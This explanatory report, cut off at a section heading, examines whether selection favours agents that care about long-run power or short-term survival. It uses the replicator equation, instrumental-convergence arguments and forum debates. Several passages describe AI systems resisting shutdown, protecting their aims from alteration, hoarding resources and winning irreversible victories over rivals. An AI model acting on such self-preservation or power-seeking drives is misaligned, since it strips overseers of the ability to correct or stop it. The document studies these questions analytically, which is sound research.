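# Does selection favour agents that care about long-run power or agents that pursue short-term survival?

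## The question and the ideas it rests on

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about which agents would survive prolonged competition with one another. On one view, only agents that care about power in the distant future, or behave as if they did, survive selection. On the opposing view, selection removes agents that neglect the next round of competition, and what helps in that round often does harm later. People argued for both views in a 2024 exchange on an internet forum. Biologists also ask versions of the question about animals, and economists ask them about investors.

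An agent, roughly, is anything that has aims and beliefs about the world and acts in the way it expects to serve those aims. Long-run power is control over resources and events in the distant future, held by the agent or by successors that share its aims. The definition includes successors because few agents can expect to last that long themselves. A dynasty whose heirs want something quite different has not kept its founder's power in this sense. Short-term survival means lasting through, or multiplying in, the next round of competition, whatever happens afterwards. A round lasts a season for an annual plant and perhaps a budget year for a firm.

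Long-run power depends on short-term survival, because an agent can hold power in the distant future only if it or its successors get through every round before then. The dispute is about cases where the two conflict, as when an agent could win now by using up a reserve that it will need later.

### What selection requires

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some heritable variants persist or multiply more than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation). Their differences must be linked to different rates of survival and reproduction (differential success). Offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heritability). Lewontin argued that the population will change as long as all three conditions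 hold.

The three conditions are very general. Offspring can resemble their parents through culture as well as genes, and the conditions do not require competition for anything scarce. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population still rises. A later section discusses whether AI systems meet the conditions.

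Selection doesn't require foresight either, and it can act on molecules, which don't want anything. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed strands of RNA with the enzyme that copies them, without any cells. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The mutant was therefore fitter only in the environment that contained the substance.

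Philosophers have found gaps in the three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several counterexamples, including one from Peter Godfrey-Smith in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but one reproduces twice as fast. The faster one spreads, even though both have the same number of offspring per parent. It is therefore safer to treat fitness as the expected rate at which a variant multiplies or persists.

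A rate is measured over some span of time, and the choice of span can change which variant has the higher rate. Lewontin's later statement of the conditions, from 1978, allows for variants that leave different numbers of offspring "either immediately or in remote generations". The geneticist Ronald Fisher had already counted beyond the first generation in 1930, to explain why males and females are about equally common even in species where most males never mate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) retells his argument. Suppose females outnumber males. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has more children than the average female. A parent that produces mostly sons has no more children than its neighbours, so counting only children would show no selection. But that parent can expect more grandchildren, so a tendency to produce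 sons spreads until the numbers even out.

### How fast a variant spreads

The standard model of selection is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f_average)

Here x_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and dx_i/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time, t. The fitness of type i, f_i, is its growth rate at that moment, and f_average is the population's mean growth rate, with each type weighted by its share. A type gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly, even if its numbers are still rising.

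*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) derives the replicator equation from one assumption, that each type's numbers P_i grow at the rate f_i P_i. The type's share x_i is P_i divided by the total of all types. Differentiating that fraction shows that the share changes at the rate x_i f_i, from the type's own growth, minus x_i f_average, the reduction due to growth in the total. The derivation does not require the types to be living things, and researchers apply the same mathematics to the spread of beliefs and norms.

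With only two types, the solution is simple to state using the odds of the rarer type, which are its share divided by the other type's share. If its growth rate is higher by a constant s, the natural logarithm of its odds rises by s per unit of time. For example, a type that starts at 1% of the population and grows faster by 0.1 per step has starting odds of 1 to 99, with a logarithm of about −4.60. At a share of 5%, its odds are 1 to 19, with a logarithm of about −2.94. The difference is about 1.65, so the type reaches 5% after about 17 steps. It reaches 50%, where the logarithm of the odds is zero, after about 46 steps, and 99% after about 92. If the advantage were a tenth as large, each of these times would be ten times as long.

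*Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explains how epidemiologists apply this relation to real data. They plot the logarithm of a new virus variant's odds against time, fit a straight line, and take the slope as the variant's growth advantage over the older strains.

The curve depends on assumptions that matter later. The equation only describes competition among types that already exist, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would have done. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, adds drift, the effect of chance in finite populations. In his model, the population size stays constant because at each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and one individual picked at random dies. A single newcomer with a fitness advantage of 0.1 takes over a large population only about 9% of the time. Otherwise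 it dies out by bad luck while still rare.

Growth rates can also change. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, distinguishes two ways this happens. A type's advantage may depend on how crowded the population is, or on how common each type is. As an example of crowding, if two types grow at different speeds but level off at the same maximum size, the faster type's advantage shrinks towards nothing as the space fills up. Baez considers the general case, in which each type's fitness may depend on the numbers of all the others, and concludes that differences in fitness always change the make-up of a population but need not raise its average fitness.

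The most important case for this dispute is a growth rate that changes over time. A type might grow faster than its rivals by 0.1 per step for 20 steps, by using up something it depends on, and then grow more slowly than they do by 0.1 per step for the next 40. If it starts at 1% of the population, it reaches about 7% at step 20 and falls to about 0.14% by step 60. It is fitter over 20 steps but less fit over 60, so "fitter" is ambiguous unless we specify a time span. The rivals' later advantage doesn't help them during the first 20 steps, because the equation contains only current growth rates. If they died out in that period, they would never gain that advantage.

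### Wanting something and acting as if one wanted it

The replicator equation describes what types do, but the dispute is partly about what agents care about. Philosophers distinguish final aims, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental aims, which it wants because they serve another aim. The same object can be either, as money is an instrumental aim for someone who wants it in order to travel and a final aim for a miser.

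The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the example of a robot whose only final aim is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is destroyed, so if it reasons well, it steps out of the way of a lorry, keeps its battery charged and perhaps resists being switched off. An observer would see it protecting its existence, though it does not value existence for its own sake. Only in an unusual situation would it act differently from a robot that valued its own survival above everything else. For example, it would throw itself under the lorry if that were the surest way to get the coffee delivered.

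The coffee robot illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final aims will want the same means, such as survival and resources. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves from harm, acquiring resources and using them efficiently, and keeping their own aims from being altered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the thesis in general form in *The superintelligent will*. He argued that agents with any of a wide range of final aims will pursue similar intermediate aims, provided they are intelligent enough, because these help them achieve their final ones.

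Most items on such lists are forms of power or ways to get it, so many later writers have named power itself as a convergent aim. How far this holds is disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports two sceptics. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental aims are convergent but doubts that seeking power is one of them, and David Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical proofs do not establish what their users need them to. Tarsney himself imagines a rational agent whose final aims come from a lottery that is impartial between all possible outcomes, and asks what it would probably do. He concludes that power is a convergent aim in a limited sense. It is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final aims, and in those cases the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents with a good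 chance of near-absolute power.

Instrumental convergence and selection are different reasons to expect agents that hold on to life and resources. Instrumental convergence follows from an agent's aims when it reasons well, and it would apply to a single agent with no competitors. Selection needs a population but no reasoning, as the strands of RNA show. An argument that long competition leaves only power-seekers may rely on either or both.

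### Three claims that are easily run together

The statement that "selection favours agents that care about long-run power" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Agents that care about long-run power are not selected out.
- (b) In the end, all survivors behave as if they cared about long-run power.
- (c) In the end, all survivors do care about long-run power.

Claim (a) is by far the weakest, and it does not imply (b). Imagine a population of planners, who care about the distant future and save for it, and opportunists, who take the nearest gain. Suppose both types grow by 0.05 per step. Each type's growth rate then equals the average, so the replicator equation gives zero change in their shares, and planners who start at 30% of the population stay at 30%. Claim (a) is true because selection has not removed the planners, but (b) is false because 70% of the survivors behave like opportunists.

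The two types' growth rates need not be equal at every mixture. Suppose opportunists live by raiding the planners' stores. They do well while they are rare, but when they are common there is little left to raid. If each type does better when it is the rarer of the two, selection maintains a mixture of both. Biologists know many such cases. In a finite population with equal growth rates, chance would eventually leave only one type, and Krug shows that each type's probability of being that one equals its starting share. Planners who started at 30% of the population would therefore disappear seven times in ten. That would not count against (a), because they would have lost by luck and not through lower fitness.

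Getting from (a) to (b) therefore requires showing that every other way of behaving has lower fitness over the whole period, not just that caring about the long run does no harm.

(b) does not imply (c) either. Three landowners might run their estates in exactly the same way, putting most of their earnings back into the land, insuring against bad years and training careful heirs, but for different reasons. One wants lasting power for its own sake. Another wants a forest to stand on the land in a thousand years, and wants power only as a means to that. The third follows rules copied from a predecessor and never thinks about the distant future. Because they behave identically, their estates grow at the same rate and selection does not change their relative shares. A population of only rule-followers would therefore satisfy (b) even though nobody in it cared about long-run power.

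Whether the forester cares about long-run power depends on whether "care" covers instrumental aims or only final ones. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect many agents like the forester, so it supports (c) at most in the looser sense, which includes instrumental aims. A defender of (c) could reply that copied rules fail when conditions change, while an agent that wants lasting power can work out new ones. That may well be right, but it is an extra premise that (b) does not supply, about how often conditions change and how well each kind of agent copes when they do.

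The opposing view also has a strong form and a milder one. The strong form is that (a) is false, because attending to the distant future takes effort or means giving up gains now, so short-sighted rivals push out far-sighted agents. The milder form is that some far-sighted agents survive but (b) is false, because plenty of short-sighted agents survive beside them.

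## The case that selection favours agents that care about long-run power

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that selection does not favour selfish aims as such, although many people expect prolonged competition to leave only self-interest. Suppose a philanthropist wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the philanthropist began by making people happy, the rival could expand unchecked. The philanthropist would do better to gather resources just as fast, or to join with others to stop the rival, and then use those resources to make people happy later. Anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, therefore has grounds to survive, acquire resources and defend them.

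### Why patience might win

Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, which means giving later benefits nearly as much weight as earlier ones. He assumes that the present generation creates the next one and that its values guide how it does so. The people who care most about the future will then do the most to shape it, and after enough generations, preferences about one's own near future will have little influence. On this view, influence in a thousand years will lie mainly with whoever carries on the aims of people who care today about what happens then.

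He gives examples from finance, demographics and government. Patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth. If two investors start with equal sums and earn 5% a year, but one spends four-fifths of the return and the other one-fifth, the thriftier investor is about 19 times as rich after a century. (A later section covers economists' theorems about patient savers.) People who care about the future may also have more children as a way to influence it. And people who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win victories today.

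Finance is the best of these examples because a fund can keep reinvesting for as long as its trustees follow a rule to do so. Children may not share their parents' concern for the future, so that concern may not spread even if it leads people to have large families. A politician who gives up victories today may soon have no influence left.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the argument with the replicator equation. He divides the population into people who care strongly about the distant future and people who don't. If the far-sighted group starts at 1% and its growth rate is higher by 0.5 a year, it makes up about 10% of the population after five years and 60% after ten. Crawford also proves that if the far-sighted always grow faster, their share approaches 100%. His proof assumes that growth rates depend only on the current make-up of the population.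 If the advantage instead fades with time, the shares can stay almost where they began. For example, an advantage that starts at 0.1 per step and halves at every step adds up to only 0.2, so a group that starts at 1% never exceeds about 1.2%. The advantage might fade like this if short-sighted people copied the habits of the far-sighted.

Christiano called the trend towards patience "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future", though he acknowledged that obstacles to it might persist indefinitely. His hope that the future will be kind also assumes that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic.

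### Why history looks otherwise

Christiano admits that history does not seem to fit his argument. One of the two reasons he gives is that animals, including humans, rarely choose actions by reasoning backwards from a distant outcome. Their large-scale goals emerge from many drives and rules of thumb that they follow short-sightedly. Evolution could therefore get them to multiply and gather resources only by giving them goals that lead directly to those results. He sees something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

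The other reason is value drift, the change in aims from an agent to its successors. Parents can extend their influence only through children, who are very imperfect copies of them. A charitable foundation has to hire staff, so its values slowly drift back towards those of the people available for hire. Selection can build up only traits that are reliably passed on, and a reasoned concern for the distant future has not been reliably passed on. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could change this, if each generation could directly set the characteristics and values of the next.

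These explanations keep the historical record from counting against the argument, but they also mean that the record gives it little support. The argument is now a prediction about agents quite unlike those that selection has produced so far. A reader of Christiano's post asked whether far-sighted systems with stable values, even if humans learn to build them, might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only through some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. That exception could matter a great deal, since a single such victory would end the competition before patience paid off. He also conceded that human values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence.

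The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar forecast in *Long Views Are Coming*. He expects competition to keep selecting for longer views until those who hold them dominate. He describes history as a fierce competition between organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, but concedes that nearly all the behaviour it has produced concerns the short term. He thinks this is because long-range planning is much harder. Predators and prey plan over short stretches of a chase. Human foragers didn't plan much further ahead, and it took a lot of cultural selection to get farmers to plan for a year, saving grain to eat in winter and seed to sow in spring. Modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at much longer ones.

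Hanson's examples of planning horizons lengthening, from part of a chase to a few years, are evidence of a greater ability to plan, but little evidence that anyone cares more about the distant future than before. Hanson notes that even immortal beings could put the short run first. He also suspects that poor incentives hold planning back. A five-year plan that fails can wreck a career, but someone can make a comfortable living from a fifty-year plan that fails after they retire. If he is right, long-term planners get little of the feedback that would teach them to plan better, and it is unclear why continued competition would fix this without deliberate reform. He proposes reforms such as markets in which people bet on long-term outcomes.

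### A more modest claim

The argument came up again in 2024, in a discussion of whether powerful AI systems might care about humans very slightly. In comments collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, Christiano had argued that selection puts almost no pressure on tiny amounts of kindness. To see why, suppose a ruthless type grows by 0.05 per step, and a slightly kind type would grow just as fast except that it spends a millionth of its gains helping the weak. The kind type's growth rate is lower by 0.00000005 per step, so the ratio of the kind type to the ruthless type takes about 14 million steps to halve.

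Another participant doubted that such kindness would last, arguing that AI systems would build further AI systems, those best at seizing resources would multiply, and competition would wear away any small concern for humans. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked in reply whether we shouldn't expect selection ultimately to favour just one trait, caring mostly about long-run power. Such an agent can do whatever secures that power, so it should compete as well as any other, and it can still be a little kind because power is not the only thing it cares about.

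A critic objected that Greenblatt is himself a product of evolution, and asked whether he mostly cares about long-run power. Greenblatt said he does, tentatively putting the figure at 98%, though he wants power for values like those he would hold after reflection. One person's report about himself is slight evidence about evolved agents in general, and his clarification of the original claim matters more. He had meant only that selection would not remove systems that mostly care about long-run power. He had no strong view on whether other systems would also persist, especially early on, and gave human evolution as an example. If evolutionary pressure continued forever, he expected every system to end up acting very much like one that cared only about long-run power, though its motives might be different.

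In the terms of the previous section, Greenblatt asserts (a), that selection does not remove such agents. He accepts (b), that all survivors behave like them, only if competition never ends, and he does not assert (c), that all survivors share their motives. A commenter on Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) goes further, expecting evolution to eventually produce beings that consciously try to maximise their long-run fitness. The commenter warns against equating this with having more descendants, because genetic fitness also depends on relatives who are not descendants, and what counts as fitness for other kinds of agents will depend on how they reproduce.

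Greenblatt also described circumstances in which kindness would require a lot of resources. If AI systems raced one another without any ability to coordinate, their energy production might heat the Earth until its oceans boiled. Keeping humans alive would then require huge shelters, and an agent that gave human welfare a millionth of its concern would not build them. He was optimistic that AI systems would coordinate before this happened. Christiano similarly conceded that an AI system would eventually stop being kind if it were trained for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability. So whether an aim survives competition depends on how much it disadvantages the agent while the competition lasts.

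### Why final aims might hardly matter

In 2012 Carl Shulman described an extreme case in which two neighbouring civilisations begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can also expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

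The Eudaimonians' one handicap is that their probes must carry instructions for creating happy lives at the end. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might add a billionth to this store. The rest of the probe, including its fuel and machinery, could have far more mass than the store, so Shulman suggested a delay of about one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make a much bigger difference.

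The trillionth is only a rough guess, and the conclusion depends on assumptions about the universe and the probes. Because space is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. Without that limit, even this tiny handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take virtually everything. The Eudaimonians' instructions must also survive billions of years of copying. Shulman expected them to, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes harmful mutations far rarer than in living things. Colonists can also use vast resources for small gains in speed, for example by taking apart whole solar systems to build rockets. The Eudaimonians would have to match this at first, but Shulman argued that it would stop being worthwhile as the universe filled up, leaving plenty of resources for happy lives.

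Hanson replied that the plan could work for colonists patient enough to first compete as aggressively as everyone else, but that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another reader worried that colonists might have to keep devoting all their resources to defence. That would be a more serious problem than the weight of the instructions, because the colonists might never get to live happy lives. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would make defence easier, and that colonists could at least use up their resources quickly.

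The Eudaimonians lose so little because they can postpone pursuing their aim. They value happy lives in ten billion years as much as happy lives today. A civilisation that wanted its present members to live well would have to use resources on them throughout the race, which would slow it by much more than a trillionth. Selection is therefore nearly neutral only between final aims that concern the distant future and barely slow a civilisation until then.

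The argument gives no reason to expect patient agents with kind aims to beat patient agents with other aims. Crawford makes this point against Christiano by adding fanatics to his model, people who care strongly about the distant future but have aims Christiano would find abhorrent. In one run, patient altruists start at 1% with a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else grows at a rate of 1. The altruists' share climbs to just over 20% and then falls as the fanatics take over. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and thinks it implausible that any fanatical group would keep such a lead. But even a small difference in growth rates between two patient groups would eventually decide which one dominates, and patience alone doesn't determine which group would have the advantage.

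### The conditions of the imitation argument

Greenblatt and Shulman both rely on what this report calls the imitation argument, that an agent with long-run aims can copy whatever behaviour wins now and spend the gains on its aims later. (A close relative in writing on AI is the strategy-stealing assumption, whose failures come up in a later section.) The argument needs five conditions:

1. The agent foresees which behaviour wins.
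2. Planning is cheap compared with what it gains.
3. The agent is willing to do what wins, even when its final aims count against it.
4. The agent's aims survive in its successors.
5. Competition lasts long enough for the gains to arrive.

The first four conditions can be expressed as gains and losses in growth. Compare far-sighted agents with rivals that follow a successful rule of thumb and never think about the distant future. While the far-sighted agents are rare, the logarithm of their odds changes at each step by roughly

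s = b − c − w − d

For agents that care about long-run power, b is the extra growth from foresight, c is the growth lost to planning, w is the growth lost by refusing some winning moves, and d is the fraction of their successors that lose the original aims at each step.

If the far-sighted agents only copy their rivals, perfectly and without loss, all four terms are zero and so is s. Their share then changes only by chance. Imitation alone therefore supports claim (a), but it does not show that far-sighted agents will spread. Selection makes them spread only if b is larger than the combined losses. Christiano's investors are an example of how this could happen, since patient people reinvest more. Agents that foresee a change in conditions could also gain on rivals whose rules of thumb no longer work.

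Foresight gives an agent an advantage only if it works better than the alternatives. A rival that tries many things at random and repeats what works may find the winning behaviour sooner than an agent that tries to deduce it, in which case b would be negative. Hanson's examples suggest that b has usually been small for plans longer than a few years, or that c has been large. Either could be different for machines, but the case that selection favours agents that care about long-run power depends on such a change, which has not yet happened over long timescales.

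Crawford gives several reasons why kind, far-sighted people might hesitate to take drastic action even when they are able to. They are more sensitive to how much is at stake, more aware that their actions could go wrong, and less sure that they would keep their present values after reflection. Short-sighted people feel these concerns less and may reshape institutions for their own immediate benefit. Crawford considers Donald Trump short-sighted, and cites his decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement as one with possible long-term effects. But affecting the distant future is different from holding power in it, so the example shows less than Crawford suggests. A ruler can do damage to a river that lasts for centuries without gaining any control over what people do there. Crawford's point about hesitation is stronger, since agents that hold back for good reasons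 may lose to agents that don't.

Value drift may be the largest of the losses. If 1% of an agent's successors lose its aims in each generation, and nothing offsets this, the share of the population with those aims halves about every 69 generations. Shulman's trillionth is negligible next to such a loss. This is why he relies heavily on error correction, and why Greenblatt argued that keeping values stable, which was hard in the past, will be easier for AI systems. Computers can easily copy data exactly, but an agent may also want its successors to learn and improve, and it is less obvious that their aims would stay fixed as they changed in other ways.

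The last condition is that competition lasts long enough, because the benefits of patience tend to come late. If competition stops early, it favours whoever is ahead at that moment. It could stop because one competitor destroys the others, or because of lock-in, a state in which the aims that govern the future no longer change through competition. Claim (b) needs even more time than (a), since it requires every other way of behaving to disappear.

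The case depends on these conditions. Far-sighted agents lose, even though their reasoning is correct, if planning uses too many resources or if their aims change when they are copied. If the conditions hold, critics can't rebut the case by pointing out that an agent must survive the short term first, because a far-sighted agent would see this too and act on it.

### Aims that do not call for power

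An agent could meet all five conditions and still not seek power, because its long-run aim might not call for it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he says, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, which would delay the delivery.

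Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. She is as likely to be pleased by one possible course of history as by any other, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the rest. In a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one keeps her alive and the other destroys her. When there are more options or several choices in a row, she is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance or that lead to more choices later. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.

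Gallow shows that having more choices later can be quite different from having power or surviving. Suppose an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because far more of her possible plans begin with playing.

The tendency to keep one's desires helps the case for long-run power, since agents that want to preserve their aims will try to meet the fourth condition. The lack of any general tendency towards survival or resources weakens the case, because we can't assume that an arbitrary aim will lead to competitive behaviour. But most aims that people have in mind are very unlike the desires Gallow draws at random. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible, or as much of anything as possible, ranks histories by a single quantity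 that more resources usually increase, while random desires have no such pattern.

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about the random draw and finds more truth in the thesis. He measures power by the range of prospects an agent can bring about, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every prospect that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that position and will accept some risk to get it. Survival and all-purpose resources such as money roughly fit these descriptions. Tarsney's results are also more general than the earlier theorems that David Thorstad criticised. Those theorems assume that the agent's final aim is to maximise a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, and they make specific assumptions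 about the agent's situation.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two devices. The first, a shield, lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second, a lever, lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that would hate one outcome and be content with any of the others prefers the shield, while an agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the others prefers the lever. Ranking the devices by how much power they give therefore can't predict both choices.

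Tarsney adds that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many competitors, where seeking power is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life. A world of prolonged competition is like this, so defenders of the case cannot simply assume that all the competitors will want power as a means to their other aims.

However, claim (a) is about agents that do care about long-run power, so it can still hold even if few aims lead agents to care about it. Far-sighted agents will spread if some exist at the start and grow faster than the rest, and being rare only delays this. If one agent in a thousand begins with an aim that calls for long-run power, and such agents grow faster by 0.1 per step, they reach half the population after about 69 steps, compared with 46 if they begin at 1%.

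Claim (b) faces a further difficulty even when the advantage exists. An agent that wants a quiet life might keep a small, secure holding while power-seekers take everything else. Its share would shrink towards zero as theirs grew, but it would survive. To eliminate it, the power-seekers would need both a reason and the means to take its holding, and growing faster elsewhere does not by itself give them either.

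## The case that selection favours short-term survival

Greenblatt's critic rejected even the narrow claim that selection would not remove systems that optimise for long-run power, replying that in Darwinian settings it often does. A benefit in the distant future is no use to an agent that dies first, and an agent's short-term needs often conflict with its long-term ones. The critic therefore expected the survivors to behave as if they were optimising for short-term survival, and thought the point so trivial that Greenblatt would probably agree.

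An agent clearly has to stay alive to benefit later. The objection counts against (a), the claim that selection does not remove agents that care about long-run power, only if such agents tend to give up too much now for later gains.

### Niceness and power in a tribe

The critic illustrated the objection with human tribes, warning that the example was probably wrong in some details. A tribe's leaders control its collective resources, so anyone who wants power should try to become a leader, and the best ways of doing so are generally not nice. But tribes have leaders only because people live in groups, and people live in groups because most other members are pleasant to be with. On this account, strong selection for niceness created the structures that power-seekers exploit. The critic was describing the environment in which humans evolved and did not claim that every selection process produces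 niceness.

If the account is right, selection can strongly favour a trait that has little to do with seeking power. The account also suggests that power-seekers do best as a minority, since a tribe made up entirely of them might break up and leave them nobody to lead. That would count against (b), the claim that all survivors end up behaving as if they cared about long-run power.

In the example, power-seekers run the tribe, so it does not show that selection removes them. It also contains no clear conflict between the short run and the long run. Being nice could bring both a share of the meat this week and allies for life, and a leader who enjoys status this year need not care about the distant future.

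Selection may also have favoured the desire for status directly. One contributor to *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* thinks the genome builds an innate status drive into the brain, stronger in some people than in others. Another thinks people seek status because it is useful for many other things. If the first is right, niceness and status-seeking both evolved without either displacing the other. *Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason not to generalise from humans. It describes kindness as merely a correlate of fitness, and predicts that a very different mind would fill the same role with something humans would not recognise as nice.

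### Selection has no foresight

Evolutionary biology gives the objection firmer support. *George Christopher Williams* (Stearns, 2011) credits the biologist George Williams with changing how people understand adaptation by stressing that selection acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species. A gene that would save the species in a thousand generations still becomes rarer now if its carriers leave fewer offspring.

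In his lecture *Sustainability doesn't come naturally*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (2001) says, "Only the past can have an influence, not the future." He explains that animals behave as if they were striving for the future of their genes because they inherited those genes from ancestors whose behaviour had kept them going. This works as long as future conditions are similar enough to past ones. When they are not, the species often dies out.

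His best-known application concerns the "prudent predator", which some theorists in the 1960s suggested spares enough prey to let the herd recover. Reason's *Richard Dawkins and the Future* reports his answer that a single greedy mutant would quickly outbreed the prudent members of its species. Suppose 100 lions share a herd of antelope, and one lion kills ten more than its share. Those ten would have bred, so the lions will later have 30 fewer antelope between them, or 0.3 fewer each. The greedy lion gains 9.7 antelope overall, and every other lion loses 0.3. If all the lions do the same, each gains ten antelope and later loses 30.

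Dawkins argues that selection can't stop greedy lions before the antelope run out, even though the lions will starve too, because it doesn't act on future consequences or between rival groups. Writing about Williams's book on adaptation, he lists prudent hunting alongside the idea that old animals die to make room for young ones. Both ideas assume that selection works for the good of the species. An audience member at the 2001 lecture asked whether prudent predators might eliminate a maverick. According to The Environment Foundation's *Sustainability Doesn't Come Naturally*, Dawkins knew of no direct example, but he thought something a little like it was possible in theory among animals that know one another as individuals, such as wolves or lions hunting in packs.

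Reason sums up the argument as meaning that short-term advantage will always outcompete long-term prudence. That is too strong. The greedy lion wins because the other 99 bear nearly all of the cost. If each lion and its offspring had to live off their own fenced herd, the greedy line would bear the whole loss of 30 antelope, and the prudent lines would overtake it once the shortage came. Dawkins himself gave the example of farmers who overgraze a common pasture, and accepted that dividing the land among them is one good way to stop it. (A later section covers real cases from nature.)

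The principle also doesn't imply that selection must produce creatures without foresight. Dawkins thinks human brains can plan for the distant future, although the process that made them could not. But the principle does restrict how such an ability could have arisen. Planning for winter could spread because winters recurred and the animals that planned survived them, but no animal could inherit a readiness for something that had never affected its ancestors' survival.

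Foresight alone would not save the antelope either. A lion that foresaw the antelope dying out would also know that any it spared would probably feed another lion. Unless it could get the others to hold back, it would do best to join in, and its behaviour would look the same as that of a lion that thought only about its next meal.

### An investment over ten generations

A small calculation shows how an investment can be fatal even if it would pay in the end. In a population of 500, five individuals have a trait that slows their growth by 20% for ten generations and brings them a large gain afterwards. Everyone else just replaces themselves, so the population stays at about 500. After ten generations the expected number of investors is

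5 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.54

In most cases, then, no investors are left to benefit from the gain. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent chance events), the investors have died out by the tenth generation about 83% of the time.

Much of the danger to investors comes from their small numbers. If 250 of the 500 had the trait, the ratio of investors to others would fall from 1:1 to about 1:9, leaving roughly 48 investors, more than enough to last until the gain. If they then grew 20% faster than the rest, they would again make up half the population a little over 12 generations later, and their share would keep rising.

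### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt asked in reply whether such systems, which can surely recognise this argument, wouldn't take care of short-term survival as a means to their long-run aims. He suggested that the critic might really be claiming either that irrationality is likely or that agents with long-run aims will act in ways that look short-sighted. He declined to go into detail.

The five investors in the example die out because they invest whatever their circumstances. Five agents that care just as much about the distant future, but judge when to invest, would see that they were too few and hold back. They would then grow at the same rate as everyone else, so their expected number after ten generations would still be five. Bad luck would still wipe them out about 42% of the time, as it would any five individuals in that population, but selection would not be working against them. They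 might also look for an investment that slowed their growth less. If it slowed their growth by 2% instead of 20%, their expected number after ten generations would be 4.1.

So in the example, selection removes a policy, not a concern for the future. Robin Hanson sees something like the unconditional policy in people today. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he complains that people who claim to take long views mostly debate what they collectively want and assume that competition can be controlled and overruled. He expects our descendants to treat competition as a constraint on their plans, much as Greenblatt expects far-sighted AI systems to.

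The five agents can hold back from investing until they are numerous enough to do it safely. But holding back means imitating their rivals, and imitation only keeps them level, so they can become that numerous only by luck.

Greenblatt also assumes that an agent with long-run aims will always put its survival first, but some long-run aims give an agent reason to gamble. Suppose the gain after ten generations would multiply the investors' numbers by 100. Investing then leads to an expected 54 individuals, while holding back leads to five. An agent that wants the highest expected number in the distant future should invest, even though its line will die out five times in six. Across many separate populations, these agents would disappear from most and flourish in a few. An agent that mainly wants its line to continue would decline the bet, so whether far-sighted agents secure their survival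 first depends partly on their attitude to risk.

### What planning costs

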